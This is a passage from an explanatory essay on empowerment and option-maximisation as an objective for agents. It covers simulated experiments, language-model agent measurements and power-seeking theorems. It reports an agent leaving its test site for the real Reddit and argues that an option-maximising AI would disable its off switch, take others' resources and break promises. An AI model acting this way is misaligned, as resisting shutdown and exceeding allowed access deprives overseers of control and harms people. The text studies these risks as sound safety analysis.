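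When asked which machine they would keep for work, to make new things, 75 per cent of adults and 49 per cent of children chose the one with matching slots. In a second study of 66 children and 60 adults, each machine let people control either the size or the brightness of the stars, while the other property varied at random. More than 70 per cent of each group picked the right machine for making things bigger or brighter. These answers show that even young children can recognise control and use it for a purpose.

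In the closest test of the argument, adults and children chose which machine to keep for play, with nothing in particular to make. Adults still preferred the machine with matching slots, although the share choosing it fell to 59 per cent. Only 31 per cent of children chose it, and the children's choices were spread almost evenly across the three machines.

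## What agents given this objective have done

People have many motives at once, but a programmer can give an agent empowerment as its only objective. Researchers have done this since 2005, nearly always in simulation. The early agents moved around mazes and balanced poles. By October 2026, newer ones were making tools and building shelters in a survival game. The researchers' choice of which outcomes each agent's score would cover explains a good deal of the behaviour.

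### Mazes, pendulums and bicycles

Klyubin and colleagues began with grids small enough for a computer to list every sequence of actions. In a maze, an agent that seeks empowerment moves to a cell from which it can quickly reach many others. Jung and colleagues call such a cell the best guess about where to wait when the goal is not yet known, because it roughly minimises the expected distance to a random goal.

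They also calculated three-step empowerment for a taxi on a five-by-five grid, where a passenger waits at one of four stops and one move in five goes in a random direction. The effective number of outcomes ranges from about 5 to about 16 and is higher in the middle of the grid than in the corners. It also rises near a waiting passenger and, once the passenger is on board, near the destination, because a pick-up or drop-off gives the taxi one more way to change its environment.

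Their main experiments used simulated physical systems. In one, a pendulum hangs from a motor too weak to lift it in a single push, so the agent has to rock it back and forth. The agent knows the physics exactly and considers all 125 sequences of three pushes. At each moment it chooses the push that leads to the state with the highest empowerment. It swings the pendulum upright and keeps it there, following nearly the same path as a controller designed to raise it as fast as possible.

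With the same horizon, an agent riding a bicycle stayed upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions, and many of its failures began in positions from which no rider could have recovered. A fallen bicycle has zero empowerment. The hardest task used an acrobot, a two-part robot that swings from a bar like a gymnast and can push only at the hips. Looking five steps ahead, the agent swung up into a handstand and held it. However, one of its three actions was a balancing controller the researchers had designed for the handstand, so the agent had to work out when to use it but not how to balance.

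These results are good evidence that empowerment can replace a hand-written goal when the task is to avoid falling over. Jung and colleagues point out that empowerment wouldn't make an agent hold the pendulum at an angle other than upright. They also tuned the agent knowing that they wanted it to balance, although its objective didn't mention balancing. They used the shortest horizon that produced the desired behaviour in each case, and set the amount of noise by trial and error.

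In a further experiment, the agent had to learn the pendulum's physics as it went. It settled into good behaviour after 3 episodes of 500 steps. RMAX, a standard learning algorithm rewarded for getting the pendulum upright, took between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the possible states into cells. The comparison favours the empowerment agent because its model generalised from a few examples, while RMAX had to learn about each cell separately. Jung and colleagues also gave the empowerment agent a reason to explore. The less certain it was of an action's result, the closer they moved that action's score to the highest possible empowerment. The experiment therefore doesn't show that empowerment alone makes an agent learn.

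### Building in a world of blocks

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, placed an agent in a world made of blocks that it could rearrange, as in the game Minecraft. The agent can walk, pick up a block, put it down or destroy it, and can carry only one block at a time. Its score measures its future options only by where the agent itself could be 15 steps later.

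With twelve actions, there are about 15 million billion sequences of 15 steps. Salge and colleagues tried 1,000 random sequences from each state and counted the different places where the agent ended up. The world is deterministic, so reaching a place once proves that the agent can reach it. But the sample often misses places that few sequences lead to. If one sequence in a thousand leads to a place, the sample finds it 63 per cent of the time. If one in ten thousand does, the sample finds it only about 10 per cent of the time. The agent therefore prefers states whose outcomes are easy to find by random sampling. Sampling would also remove most of the problem with the cryptocurrency password, since a random sample would almost never include the password.

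The researchers put the same program into three different bodies and let each run for 1,000 turns:

- An agent that could climb one block at a time dug into the ground and used the blocks to build staircases.
- An agent that could fly cleared blocks out of its way, since they only blocked its movement.
- An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed where it was, because it could never have got out of a hole.

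In another world, a stream of lava that killed on contact cut the agent off from most of the land. The agent picked up a block at a safe distance, placed it over the stream and crossed. It took the action that led to the highest score at every turn, without planning to build a bridge. When lava spread across the ground instead, agents built small islands, dug caves and roofed them over, or stopped the flow with dams and trenches. None died in about 50 trials, but they had a perfect model of how the lava would spread, which real agents lack.

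Salge and colleagues accept that a penalty for touching lava would also make an agent avoid it, but note that the penalty would give the agent no reason to dig caves or build bridges. The block world is also the clearest case of an agent gathering something only to gain more options. The score ignores the block the agent is carrying, so a block is useful only if it helps the agent get somewhere.

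### Guessing the action from its result

Neither exact calculation nor simple sampling works in much larger worlds. Jung and colleagues' method takes time proportional to the square of the number of action sequences, so with five actions each extra step multiplies the computing time by 25. The survival game Crafter has 17 actions, which gives about 10¹²³ sequences of a hundred steps. Random sampling would find only a tiny part of the outcomes these could produce, and it is unreliable when outcomes are noisy. Both approaches also require a model of how the world responds to each action.

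Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact calculation with a guessing game. Mutual information is symmetric, so it is also the uncertainty about the action minus the uncertainty left for someone who sees the result:

I(*A*; *S*′ | *s*) = H(*A* | *s*) − H(*A* | *S*′, *s*)

The last term is the hard one to calculate. Mohamed and Rezende train a neural network *q* to guess the action from the states before and after it, and use the quality of the guesses instead:

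I(*A*; *S*′ | *s*) ≥ H(*A* | *s*) + average of log₂ *q*(*A* | *S*′, *s*)

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to set the light switch that fails one time in ten. A network that sees the lamp and assigns a probability of 90 per cent to the matching switch position produces the correct value, 0.53 bits. A network that assigns 70 per cent produces 0.36 bits, an overconfident one that assigns 99 per cent produces 0.32, and an untrained one that always assigns 50 per cent produces 0. Bad guesses can therefore make empowerment look smaller than it is, but not larger, as long as there is enough data to estimate the average accurately.

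Training alternates between improving the network's guesses about which actions the agent took and shifting the agent's trial actions towards those the network can identify from their results. Another network learns to estimate a state's score directly, so the agent doesn't have to repeat this process in every state. The method learns from experience and needs no model of the world. Mohamed and Rezende report that it reproduces the behaviour of exact calculation in small worlds and also works from images.

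Such estimates are still hard to trust when empowerment is high. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) notes that, without assumptions about the data, a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information requires an exponential number of samples. It addresses this by learning a simplified description of the images, in which empowerment is easier to estimate.

### Counting skills instead of action sequences

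A legged robot that followed a long list of movements fixed in advance would soon fall over. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues therefore count skills, which respond to what happens on the way. Their method trains two policies together. In each episode:

1. A seeking policy moves the agent for 100 steps, towards states that it expects to be empowering.
2. The agent then draws a random code, and a skill policy acts according to that code for the rest of the episode.
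3. A classifier tries to identify the code from the state where the skill began and a later state. The skill policy earns more reward when the classifier does well, as in Gregor and colleagues' experiment with numbered skills.
4. The average reward the agent expects from eight random codes is the estimated empowerment of a state. The seeking policy uses this estimate as its own reward.

The estimate rises with the number of skills the classifier can tell apart. The true empowerment is at least as high as the estimate, because it is the most information that any set of skills could convey. A poor classifier or a poor set of skills can therefore only lower the estimate. This guarantee applies to exact averages, but neural networks only approximate them, so the estimate can still be too high or too low.

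Ji and colleagues tested the method in four settings. Two share a walled arena with a simulated four-legged "ant" and a ball. BuilderBench has a robot gripper and three cubes.

| Setting | What the score covers | What the seeking policy does | What the skills do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | All 42 measurements of the ant and ball | Walks to the middle of the arena | Spread out across the arena |
| AntSoccer | The position of the ball | Walks to the ball | Kick and dribble it in different directions |
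| BuilderBench | The positions of the cubes | Moves the gripper behind the cubes and waits | Knock the cubes in different directions |
| Crafter | The agent's inventory | Collects materials and makes tools | Mine, build and make more tools |

For comparison, Ji and colleagues trained agents with Mohamed and Rezende's method and with LatentGCE, a later method that simplifies the world so that actions have roughly proportional effects. In the ant's arena, these agents hardly moved when the score covered everything, and they didn't reliably approach the ball when it covered only the ball. When the LatentGCE agent did reach the ball, it sometimes kicked it into a corner, which left fewer places to send it next. In BuilderBench, both kinds of agent disturbed the cubes but didn't stay near them. Complete code for the older methods wasn't public, so Ji and colleagues wrote much of it themselves,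 and the original researchers might have got better results.

Two changes to the new method made it work less well. When the skill policy always started from the usual starting state, instead of from wherever the seeking policy had taken the agent, the seeking policy often ended up far from the centre of the arena and from the cubes. With a more flexible classifier, the skills learned in AntSoccer moved the ball through only 280 of the arena's 576 squares, compared with 539 for the standard version. In the ant setting, the flexible classifier gave higher estimates of empowerment even though the agent behaved less usefully, because the classifier had learned to recognise skills from tiny movements. This is the same problem as the useless dial, except that the agent found it by itself. Ji and colleagues limit the problem by adding noise to the classifier's input, so that very small differences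 no longer help to tell skills apart.

### Tools and houses in Crafter

Crafter is the hardest of these worlds. The agent sees only part of the map, receives 1,345 numbers at each step and has to eat, drink and avoid enemies. After a billion training steps, Ji and colleagues' agents reached 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode. The best earlier agents trained without external rewards had reached about 5.5 after the same number of steps.

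In one episode, the seeking policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. Different skills then continued from that point, including making a pickaxe, mining stone, building a furnace, planting a tree and killing an enemy. The agents also learned to dodge or kill zombies and skeletons. The score leaves out health, so they had no direct reward for staying healthy, but a dead agent can't change its inventory. When Ji and colleagues rewarded an agent only for staying alive, it learned to survive but not to make complex items.

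Early in training, agents also built what the researchers call houses, made of plants and crafting tables, at night when enemies appear. The evidence is a set of selected episodes, with no figures on how often this happened or how much longer it kept agents alive. Protection may not be the only reason for the behaviour. The skill policy is rewarded for producing inventories that the classifier can tell apart, and placing a table or a plant changes the inventory by using up materials. The reward could therefore encourage agents to place these objects even if they gave no protection.

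The number of achievements is also an imperfect measure of how well an agent maximises empowerment. The skill policy's reward includes a correction that makes it a lower bound on empowerment, but the correction discourages exploration, so Ji and colleagues introduce it gradually. When they left it out, agents reached more than nine achievements, but their scores no longer estimated empowerment. When they applied it in full from the start, agents reached far fewer. Some of the success in Crafter therefore comes from training skills to be varied before the agent has a sound estimate of its empowerment.

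### How much of the gathering was built in

The inventory in Crafter has twelve entries, six for materials and six for tools. Suppose an agent stands beside a crafting table where a sword and a pickaxe each take one piece of wood to make, and it can make at most one of each. With no wood, only one inventory is possible, so its empowerment is 0 bits. With one piece, it can keep the wood or make either tool, which gives three inventories and 1.58 bits. With two pieces, it can make neither tool, either one, or both, which gives four inventories and 2 bits. Collecting wood therefore raises the agent's empowerment even if the tools never help it do anything else.

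If the score in Crafter had covered only the agent's position, wood would have added nothing unless it opened a route somewhere. The score in the block world did cover only position, and the agent still picked up blocks because it could build with them. In Crafter, the agent gathered materials partly because of how the score was defined.

Ji and colleagues used a score that in effect rewards the agent for keeping its inventory flexible. The agent earns more by holding materials it can use in different ways, not simply by having more of everything. It learned to do this even though the score doesn't specify that trees provide wood, that a table makes tools possible or that a pickaxe is needed for stone. It had to discover these chains, several of which take many steps.

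One could test how much the restriction matters by training agents in Crafter with the score covering either everything they observe or only their position. Ji and colleagues don't report either experiment. In their two ant settings, changing the score from the whole state to the ball led the ant to go to a different place and learn different skills, which suggests that the difference could be large.

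### When agents share a world

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (April 2026), Shah, Polani, Nemenman and Tiomkin studied what happens when several agents seek empowerment at once. Each agent treats the others' possible actions as noise that makes its own future harder to control. To make the calculation manageable, the researchers approximate the effect of an action as proportional to its size.

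Their simplest example has two motor-driven pendulums with an elastic cord joining their tips. Each agent's empowerment is measured only over the angle of its own pendulum 1.3 seconds ahead. If one motor is much stronger, its agent usually swings its pendulum upright and holds it there, while the cord restrains the weaker one. If the motors are similar and strong enough, both pendulums can end up upright, but each agent then generally has less empowerment than a dominant agent would, so neither outcome is best for both. The researchers also set one agent to maximise the other's empowerment instead of its own. The other agent could then get its pendulum upright even with a motor that was otherwise too weak.

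They then simulated a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. When the agents don't maximise empowerment, the whole flock soon moves in one direction, and each agent has less and less control over its own heading. When every agent maximises its control over its heading, the flock divides into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stays much higher.

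An earlier model by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner produced the opposite result. Its agents maximised the number of different views they could have in future, and they formed a single flock that moved together. Shah and colleagues attribute such differences partly to what the agents sense. Agents in both models try to keep many futures open, but they count views in Charlesworth and Turner's model and headings in the other.

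### Measuring language-model agents

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Jinyeop Song, Jeff Gore and Max Kleiman-Weiner gave language models ordinary tasks, without training them to seek empowerment, and measured how much influence the models had on what happened next. This is a measure of effective rather than potential empowerment. Their program, EELMA, converts text into lists of numbers that are similar for descriptions of the same situation. It then compares how well it can predict later text with and without the model's action as an input.

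In a small grid world and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, EELMA's estimates ranked states similarly to a direct calculation, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. Models that did better at the tasks usually had more empowerment. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason step by step, empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle.

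The relationship between empowerment and performance was less reliable in more realistic tests, which used models such as GPT-4o and o3 that are now well behind the best. In WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the two rose together in three of four areas. They did not in the fourth, an online shop, possibly because the tasks required models to reason about prices as well as navigate the site. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, had high empowerment on a copy of Reddit but did badly at the tasks there. In about 40 per cent of its attempts, it left the test site for outside pages, most often the real Reddit, where it could see many more things but could not complete the task.

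In a simulated retailer's customer-service system, smaller models scored higher on empowerment than larger ones because they invented invalid commands. Each invalid command produced a different error message, so the models' actions strongly affected what they saw next, even though all of them failed at nearly everything. This resembles Cannell's example of a command that repeats whatever the agent types. In the airline version of the test, where the models succeeded more often, larger models had more empowerment.

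Song and colleagues removed automatic login from a shop's administration site, so a model had to find a username and password on another page. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Its estimated empowerment averaged 0.15 bits when it typed a valid password and −0.11 when it typed an invalid one. True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure reflects errors in the estimate. The researchers suggest using such increases to detect agents that gain more access than intended. But the models logged in because their tasks required it, so the experiment doesn't show that language models seek options for their own sake.

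### Accumulation without a market

In these experiments, the agents have no money and nobody to trade with. WebArena includes a shop, but its tasks for language models are only errands, such as finding the price range of a printer. Apart from the clip of Entropica, none of this work shows an option-maximising agent buying low and selling high.

The evidence about accumulation is better but still limited, because both worlds with materials to gather restrict how much an agent can carry. The agent in the block world can carry only one block, and Crafter limits it to nine of each item. These experiments show that agents will collect useful things and turn them into other useful things, but not whether an agent would keep accumulating once it had far more than it could use.

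These results also give little evidence about when an agent would spend what it has. Ji and colleagues describe the seeking policy as gathering power and the skills as spending it, but the researchers chose a fixed time for switching between them. The seeking policy does use wood to make a table, because the table makes more inventories possible, but that is closer to investing than spending.

A shop in Crafter that bought and sold materials at changing prices would directly test whether trading follows from the objective. The score would have to exclude money and inventory and count only where the agent could go or what it could build. If the agent still learned to buy wood when it was cheap and sell it when it was expensive, it would be trading for the options that money provides.

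## Whether options are worth having as a final goal

An agent in Crafter that gathers wood because wood makes tools possible is doing what an agent with almost any goal in that game would do. This overlap is the main reason for thinking that options could serve as a goal in their own right. The argument has three steps:

1. Having more options helps with most goals.
2. Agents with very different distant goals will therefore act alike at first, because they need the same means.
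3. So someone who can't specify the right goal can tell an agent to maximise options instead, and it will do nearly what the right goal would have required.

In the strongest version of the argument, Cannell claims that the further ahead an agent plans, the more alike the best plans for different goals become, until nearly all of them begin the same way. Cannell thinks empowerment measures progress through those shared early steps. The main example is human beings. Reproduction comes about 10¹¹ cycles of brain activity after birth, much too far ahead for a child to plan for, so evolution gave people drives for knowledge, status and wealth, which help them reach it. Cannell also argues that people can't predict how their values will change, and that preparing for every value they might come to hold amounts to seeking empowerment.

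Uncertainty about one's future values is a good reason to keep options open. But it supports a measure like POWER better than it supports empowerment, because the value of a set of options then depends, as in Kreps's formula, on how good the best one is likely to be.

### Why most goals favour the larger side of a fork

The best evidence that options help with most goals comes from theorems by Turner and colleagues. Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left road ends in room A, and the right road leads to a hall with doors to rooms B and C. The agent can't turn back, and it is patient enough to care only about the room where it ends up. If the rooms are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order, there are six possible orders. Room A is best in two of them, and B or C is best in the other four, so going right is best twice as often as going left.

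The proof works for any values. If going left is best for a goal, swapping the values of A and B gives a goal for which going right is best. Every goal that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so goals that favour left can never be a majority. Goals that rank C highest favour right both before and after the swap, so more goals favour right than left.

In general, the theorem requires that the right side contain a copy of the left. That is, swapping pairs of states can turn everything the agent could do after going left into something it could do after going right. The agent must also have no third way of reaching the states on either side. Few real environments are this regular, especially where chance affects some places more than others.

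Turner and colleagues prove a version of the result for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. It compares where an agent can settle and ignores how it gets there. Being switched off is usually a single state with no way out. If the agent could instead settle in any of a thousand other states, and every state has a different reward, being switched off is the best ending in only 1 of every 1,001 ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Similarly, most reward functions favour staying alive in Pac-Man, although few of them resemble the game's actual score.

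These results apply to perfect plans in worlds with a finite number of fully visible states. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would also gather resources at other agents' expense, but they don't prove it.

### Trade school or college

The choice that keeps more options open isn't always the one most goals favour. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2019) gives an example suggested by Rohin Shah. A school-leaver can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third and leaves college open afterwards. Trade school therefore keeps all three careers available. With random rewards for each career, its POWER is 3/4, compared with 2/3 for college. But if each career is equally likely to be the best, a school-leaver who knows which one they want will go straight to college two times in three.

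The example ended Turner's hope of proving that agents always head for the most powerful states, since some of those states are too far out of the way. It also shows when options can stand in for a goal. A school-leaver who will discover their vocation only after the first course should choose trade school, because they can expect a career worth 3/4 instead of 2/3. Someone who already wants a career that needs college would waste time at trade school. Extra options are worth having when there is still something to learn, as with the company that could delay building its factory. An agent with options as its final goal has nothing further to learn about what it wants, so extra options never bring it this benefit.

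### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad gives the example of not being willing to rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because although money would help with many goals, other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. A proof that agents tend to keep options open doesn't show that they would sacrifice everything else for power. Thorstad also cites Dmitri Gallow, who assumed little about an agent's designers and found that agents would tend to share only a few aims: preserving options, preserving their current goals and leaving less to chance.

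This is a fair criticism of predictions about agents with several goals. It is less reassuring about an agent whose only final goal is to have options, because Thorstad's reason for not robbing the bank is that Thorstad wants other things. An agent that wanted only options would rob the bank if the money added more options than the risk of prison took away.

A later version of the paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds a thought experiment called Dreamland. Designers replace the single "switched off" state with a huge network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move freely within the network but never leave it. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so the theorem implies that most goals favour going in. If agents would go in, designers have an easy way to make them harmless.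 If they wouldn't, because counting one number of sheep is much like counting another, then the number of states is also weak evidence that agents would avoid being switched off.

Staying out is more plausible for agents with ordinary goals, since few goals depend on the number of sheep. An agent that maximises empowerment would go in, because being able to choose freely among ten thousand states gives it 13.3 bits of empowerment. The useless dial attracts it for the same reason. Dreamland adds nothing to capability-based power if counting sheep isn't on the list of goals, so an agent using that measure would stay out.

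The paper also questions what shuffling shows. Suppose Thorstad assigns a value of 1 to helping an old woman across the road and −100 to robbing her. Someone with those values swapped would prefer to rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible crimes creates many more shuffles that favour crime, without making Thorstad any more likely to commit one. The same applies to an agent whose designers have trained it to have particular values. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The shuffles may therefore show how much designers have to get right without showing how often they will fail.

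### Options that can't be ranked

Tarsney offers a partial defence of the claim that power helps with most goals. The proofs use decision trees in which an agent may value the final outcomes in any way, so they don't depend on the rewards and discounting in Turner and colleagues' model. Suppose an agent in one situation can produce every mix of probabilities over outcomes that it could produce in another, and can also shift those probabilities a little further in every direction. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will then choose the first situation, and will accept some risk to reach it. Having more money or energy may come close to giving an agent this advantage.

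Tarsney points out that this has consequences for what agents will risk, even though it sounds almost true by definition. It also implies that getting free information never reduces an agent's power, because the agent can always ignore what it learns.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices in a way that predicts what agents with unknown goals will do. The proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence over ten possible outcomes. With the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. With the second, it can give any one outcome a probability of 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each.

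An agent that is easy to please, with nine good outcomes and one bad one, would rather strike out the bad one. An agent that is hard to please, with one good outcome and nine bad ones, would rather make the good one likelier. The measures of options disagree too:

| How to judge the choice | Strike out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Average result if one outcome is worth 0 and the rest 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
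| Average result if one outcome is worth 1 and the rest 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Average result with random values, as in POWER | 0.545 | 0.568 |
| Empowerment | 0.152 bits | 0.133 bits |
| Capability-based power, each outcome a goal, ζ = 2 | −3.02 bits | −0.68 bits |

Capability-based power clearly favours the second kind of influence because each goal here is to reach one particular outcome, which assumes that the agent is hard to please. If each goal were to avoid one outcome, the first kind would score higher. Choosing a measure of options therefore requires guessing something about the agent's goals, which maximising options was supposed to make unnecessary.

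The problem shrinks as an agent comes closer to being able to bring about any outcome with certainty. Tarsney calls this ability absolute power, and no agent would prefer anything else to it. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, unless getting it requires great sacrifices or the agent is already likely to get what it wants. Tarsney thinks the convergence argument may be of little use for predicting behaviour in a world of many rivals, where every gain in power carries risks and rules out things such as a quiet private life.

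### Options that nobody uses

Even if agents with different goals begin by acting in the same way, they must eventually act differently. Turner and colleagues mention turnpike theory, a branch of economics about paths of accumulation that are best for many purposes. The theory is named after a comparison with drivers who have different destinations but share the motorway for most of a long journey, then leave by different exits. An agent that maximises options would also take the motorway, but would leave it only for a road that led to even more places.

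Charlie Steiner objected, in reply to Cannell's essay, that something that wants power as an end doesn't care what the power is for and opposes using it, because that uses it up. Steven Byrnes likewise expected such an agent to accumulate resources without spending them. Both were discussing an AI system that maximises a person's options, but the objection applies equally to an agent that maximises its own.

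Suppose two agents have £100,000 each. The first cares about what its money buys, and values each year's spending by the logarithm of the amount, with a discount factor of 0.99 a year. Its best plan is to spend 1 per cent of its wealth every year, starting with £1,000, whatever return the rest earns. The second maximises options and spends nothing. For years their accounts would look much alike, as Cannell's convergence argument implies, and the more patient the first agent is, the closer the resemblance. But everything the first agent values comes from the 1 per cent it spends, so by its standards the second agent's plan achieves nothing of value.

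Cannell replies that much apparent spending is an exchange of one kind of option for another. Dinner with friends turns money into social connections, and a trip in a submarine turns it into knowledge and a good story. Cannell accepts that this doesn't cover an expensive meal eaten alone. For such cases, Cannell proposes that the agent discount future options at about the rate people do and use values learned from people to guide short-term choices.

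Discounting alone can't solve the problem. It makes an agent prefer options it can use sooner, but no discount rate gives it a reason to use any of them. The learned values do give it a reason, but relying on them concedes part of the argument, because somebody now has to supply goals. Cannell says that empowerment is a good guide only to the long-term part of what people value, which is why the essay's title includes "almost". The designer must also decide where the short term ends. If it ends too soon, the agent may keep putting off things that take years to enjoy, and if it extends far enough, the learned values determine most of what the agent does.

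Cannell answers that short-term values are much easier to learn than long-term ones. That is plausible, since it is easier to find out that someone likes coffee than what they would want for the next century. But Byrnes thinks the values furthest from empowerment are the ones that determine whether a distant future is worth having, for example whether anyone in it enjoys their life. Cannell expects those values to be the most likely to change or disappear anyway, because competition favours whatever increases power. Even if that prediction is right, it isn't a reason to want the change.

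Byrnes also questions the argument from evolution. Play may have evolved because it gave our ancestors more control over their surroundings, but children play because it is fun, long before they could know that it is useful. Cannell largely accepts this distinction, which weakens the argument because a drive that evolved as a means can still be an end for the person who has it.

Sen's example of a person who fasts with food in the house suggests that an option can matter even to someone who turns it down. But a fast matters because of what the person gives up and why, so an agent that didn't care whether it ate or fasted would gain nothing from having food available.

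### Gaining by giving up an option

Sometimes people do better by removing one of their own options. Suppose a buyer and a seller would both accept any price for a used car between £5,000 and £10,000. If they haggle, they might settle on £7,500. But if the buyer first makes a binding promise never to pay more than £5,000, and the seller can verify it, the seller's best choice is to sell for £5,000. The buyer has given up the option of offering any higher price and pays £2,500 less than they might have by haggling.

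Whether a measure of options handles this case correctly depends on how far ahead it counts them. If the agent counts only the offers it could make now, in whole pounds, the promise reduces them from 5,001 to one, a loss of 12.3 bits. Suppose instead that the agent has £10,000, needs the car, and counts the combinations of rice and oil it could afford afterwards. Paying £5,000 instead of £7,500 leaves it with twice as much money and about four times as many combinations, a gain of about 2 bits. The promise also increases POWER and capability-based power if the agent's possible goals depend on what it buys later.

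The agent must also be able to predict how the seller will respond. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, each agent treated the others' actions as noise. A buyer that did so here would count the lost offers but not the lower price. Prediction also matters because the seller may have already made a binding promise to accept no less than £10,000, in which case the buyer's promise only prevents a sale.

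An agent that maximises options would want to be able to make binding promises, because that ability is itself an option. It would make such a promise only when doing so led to more options later. This explains the car example, but not promises that people keep because they made them or because they care about the other person. Without a contract to enforce its promise, the agent would break it as soon as doing so left more futures open. Anyone who knew this would be unwise to rely on the agent, so it would miss out on arrangements that depend on trust.

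### The newborn with every future open

Each choice in life rules something out. A newborn could still become a violinist, a surgeon or a sailor, while a fifty-year-old surgeon has few careers left to start. If we measure an agent's options by the number of lives it could still lead, people have the most options at birth, even though a newborn can't pick up a spoon.

Who scores higher on empowerment depends on the time horizon. Over the next minute, an adult can walk out of the room, make a phone call or put the kettle on, while a newborn can do almost nothing. Over fifty years, the newborn may have more possible outcomes than the adult. But, as with the code for the safe, the formula counts actions that the newborn could never find for itself.

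POWER has the same problem unless it counts only the plans an agent knows. In Turner and colleagues' example with five endings, the agent first chooses between two rooms. The left room leads to two endings, and half of the available actions lead to each. The right room leads to three, but two of those each require one exact action out of 10 to the power of ten billion. With random rewards, the right room has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find those two actions, so on the version that counts only known plans, the left room scores higher, 2/3 against 1/2. A newborn also scores low on that version, and the score rises as the child learns.

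Capability-based power takes account of both ability and delay, but the result depends on how heavily delay is discounted. Suppose an adult could attain any one of 100 goals a year from now, and a newborn, once grown up, could attain any one of 1,000 goals in twenty years, all with certainty. With ζ at 2 and a discount factor of 0.9 a year, the adult has 6.3 bits of power and the newborn 3.9. With a factor of 0.99, the adult has 6.6 bits and the newborn 9.4. Both results are reasonable, because a newborn has more possible careers ahead than a fifty-year-old surgeon but is helpless today. A measure that gave the same answer at every timescale would miss one of these facts.

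The newborn also shows why an agent can't keep its options open by refusing to choose. Someone who kept putting off the choice of a career from the age of twenty, to avoid ruling any out, would find most of them closed by seventy. An agent that maximised its options over a long horizon would foresee this and start training early. It would choose the training that opened the most further options, whether or not it would ever want to do the work.

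## Whose options: rivals, users and safety

An applicant who trains early to keep a medical career open takes a course place that somebody else can't have. An agent that maximised its own options would compete with people in the same way, for land, money and electricity as well as course places. Some researchers expect such an agent to be kind anyway. Others propose that it maximise people's options instead of its own.

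### Would a freedom-seeking machine be kind?

In the essay for Edge, Wissner-Gross argues that destructive behaviour would be unintelligent, because it is hard to reverse and so reduces the agent's future freedom. The agent would also need to understand people's feelings, since many of its goals would require their help. Wissner-Gross adds that a machine that treats humans well can think it more likely that it lives in a universe where intelligences higher than itself will treat it well.

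The argument about destruction gives the agent a reason to spare things it could use itself, but not things that only other people use. Many useful acts are also irreversible. Suppose clearing a wood lowers an agent's empowerment by 5 bits and building a factory there raises it by 8. The agent clears the wood, and its calculation leaves out the people who used to walk there.

Cooperation is also conditional. For an agent with £100 at the shop that sells rice and oil, taking a neighbour's £100 would add 1.94 bits. The agent does better to leave the money alone if the neighbour's future help is worth 3 bits, but takes it if that help is worth only 1 bit. As an agent becomes able to do more for itself, other people's help adds less, so this protection weakens. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) cites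 a 2016 analysis by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which optimal agents with arbitrary goals tended to use up the finite resources available.

According to the argument about higher intelligences, an agent's own behaviour is evidence of how strangers behave. Such evidence doesn't count towards empowerment, which measures only what the agent's actions cause. Being kind to people doesn't cause a higher intelligence to act differently unless that intelligence is watching.

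The off switch is a more direct source of conflict. An agent has no empowerment while it is off. If it has 20 bits while running and a 5 per cent chance of being switched off, its average empowerment is 19 bits, so it has a reason to disable the switch whenever doing so would reduce its empowerment by less than 1 bit. Cannell, who is optimistic about empowerment in general, writes in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that an agent seeking only its own empowerment is the dangerous kind of AI that "does not love or hate us, but simply does not care". Wissner-Gross suggests that, for safety, designers should consider having machines maximise humanity's freedom of action rather than their own.

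### Penalising the agent's own power

The opposite proposal is to give an agent an ordinary task and subtract a penalty for its own empowerment, so that it has less reason to gather resources while doing the task. The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna objected that the penalty would interfere with the task. An agent building a bridge has to affect the river crossing a great deal, and a penalty on its total influence might lead it to cancel out that effect in some strange way. Krakovna suggested penalising empowerment over only most features of the future. Someone then has to list the exempt features, which requires knowing what the task is about. The designers of the Crafter agents used this kind of knowledge when they chose to count the inventory.

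A penalty measured in bits can also miss the most dangerous actions. Dario Amodei and colleagues pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes gives an agent at most 1 bit of empowerment. The thousand-setting dial that does nothing gives about 10 bits, so the penalty for standing next to the dial would be about ten times as large.

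### Cannell's argument for maximising other people's options

Cannell claims that a safe AI system doesn't need a detailed model of human values and only needs to empower people. The argument is that at least one of these statements must be true:

1. In realistic environments, agents with different goals do not converge on seeking empowerment.
2. Seeking approximate empowerment is not useful for a general AI system.
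3. A general AI system will not learn models of itself and others.
4. A selfish system and an altruistic one differ only in whose empowerment they maximise.

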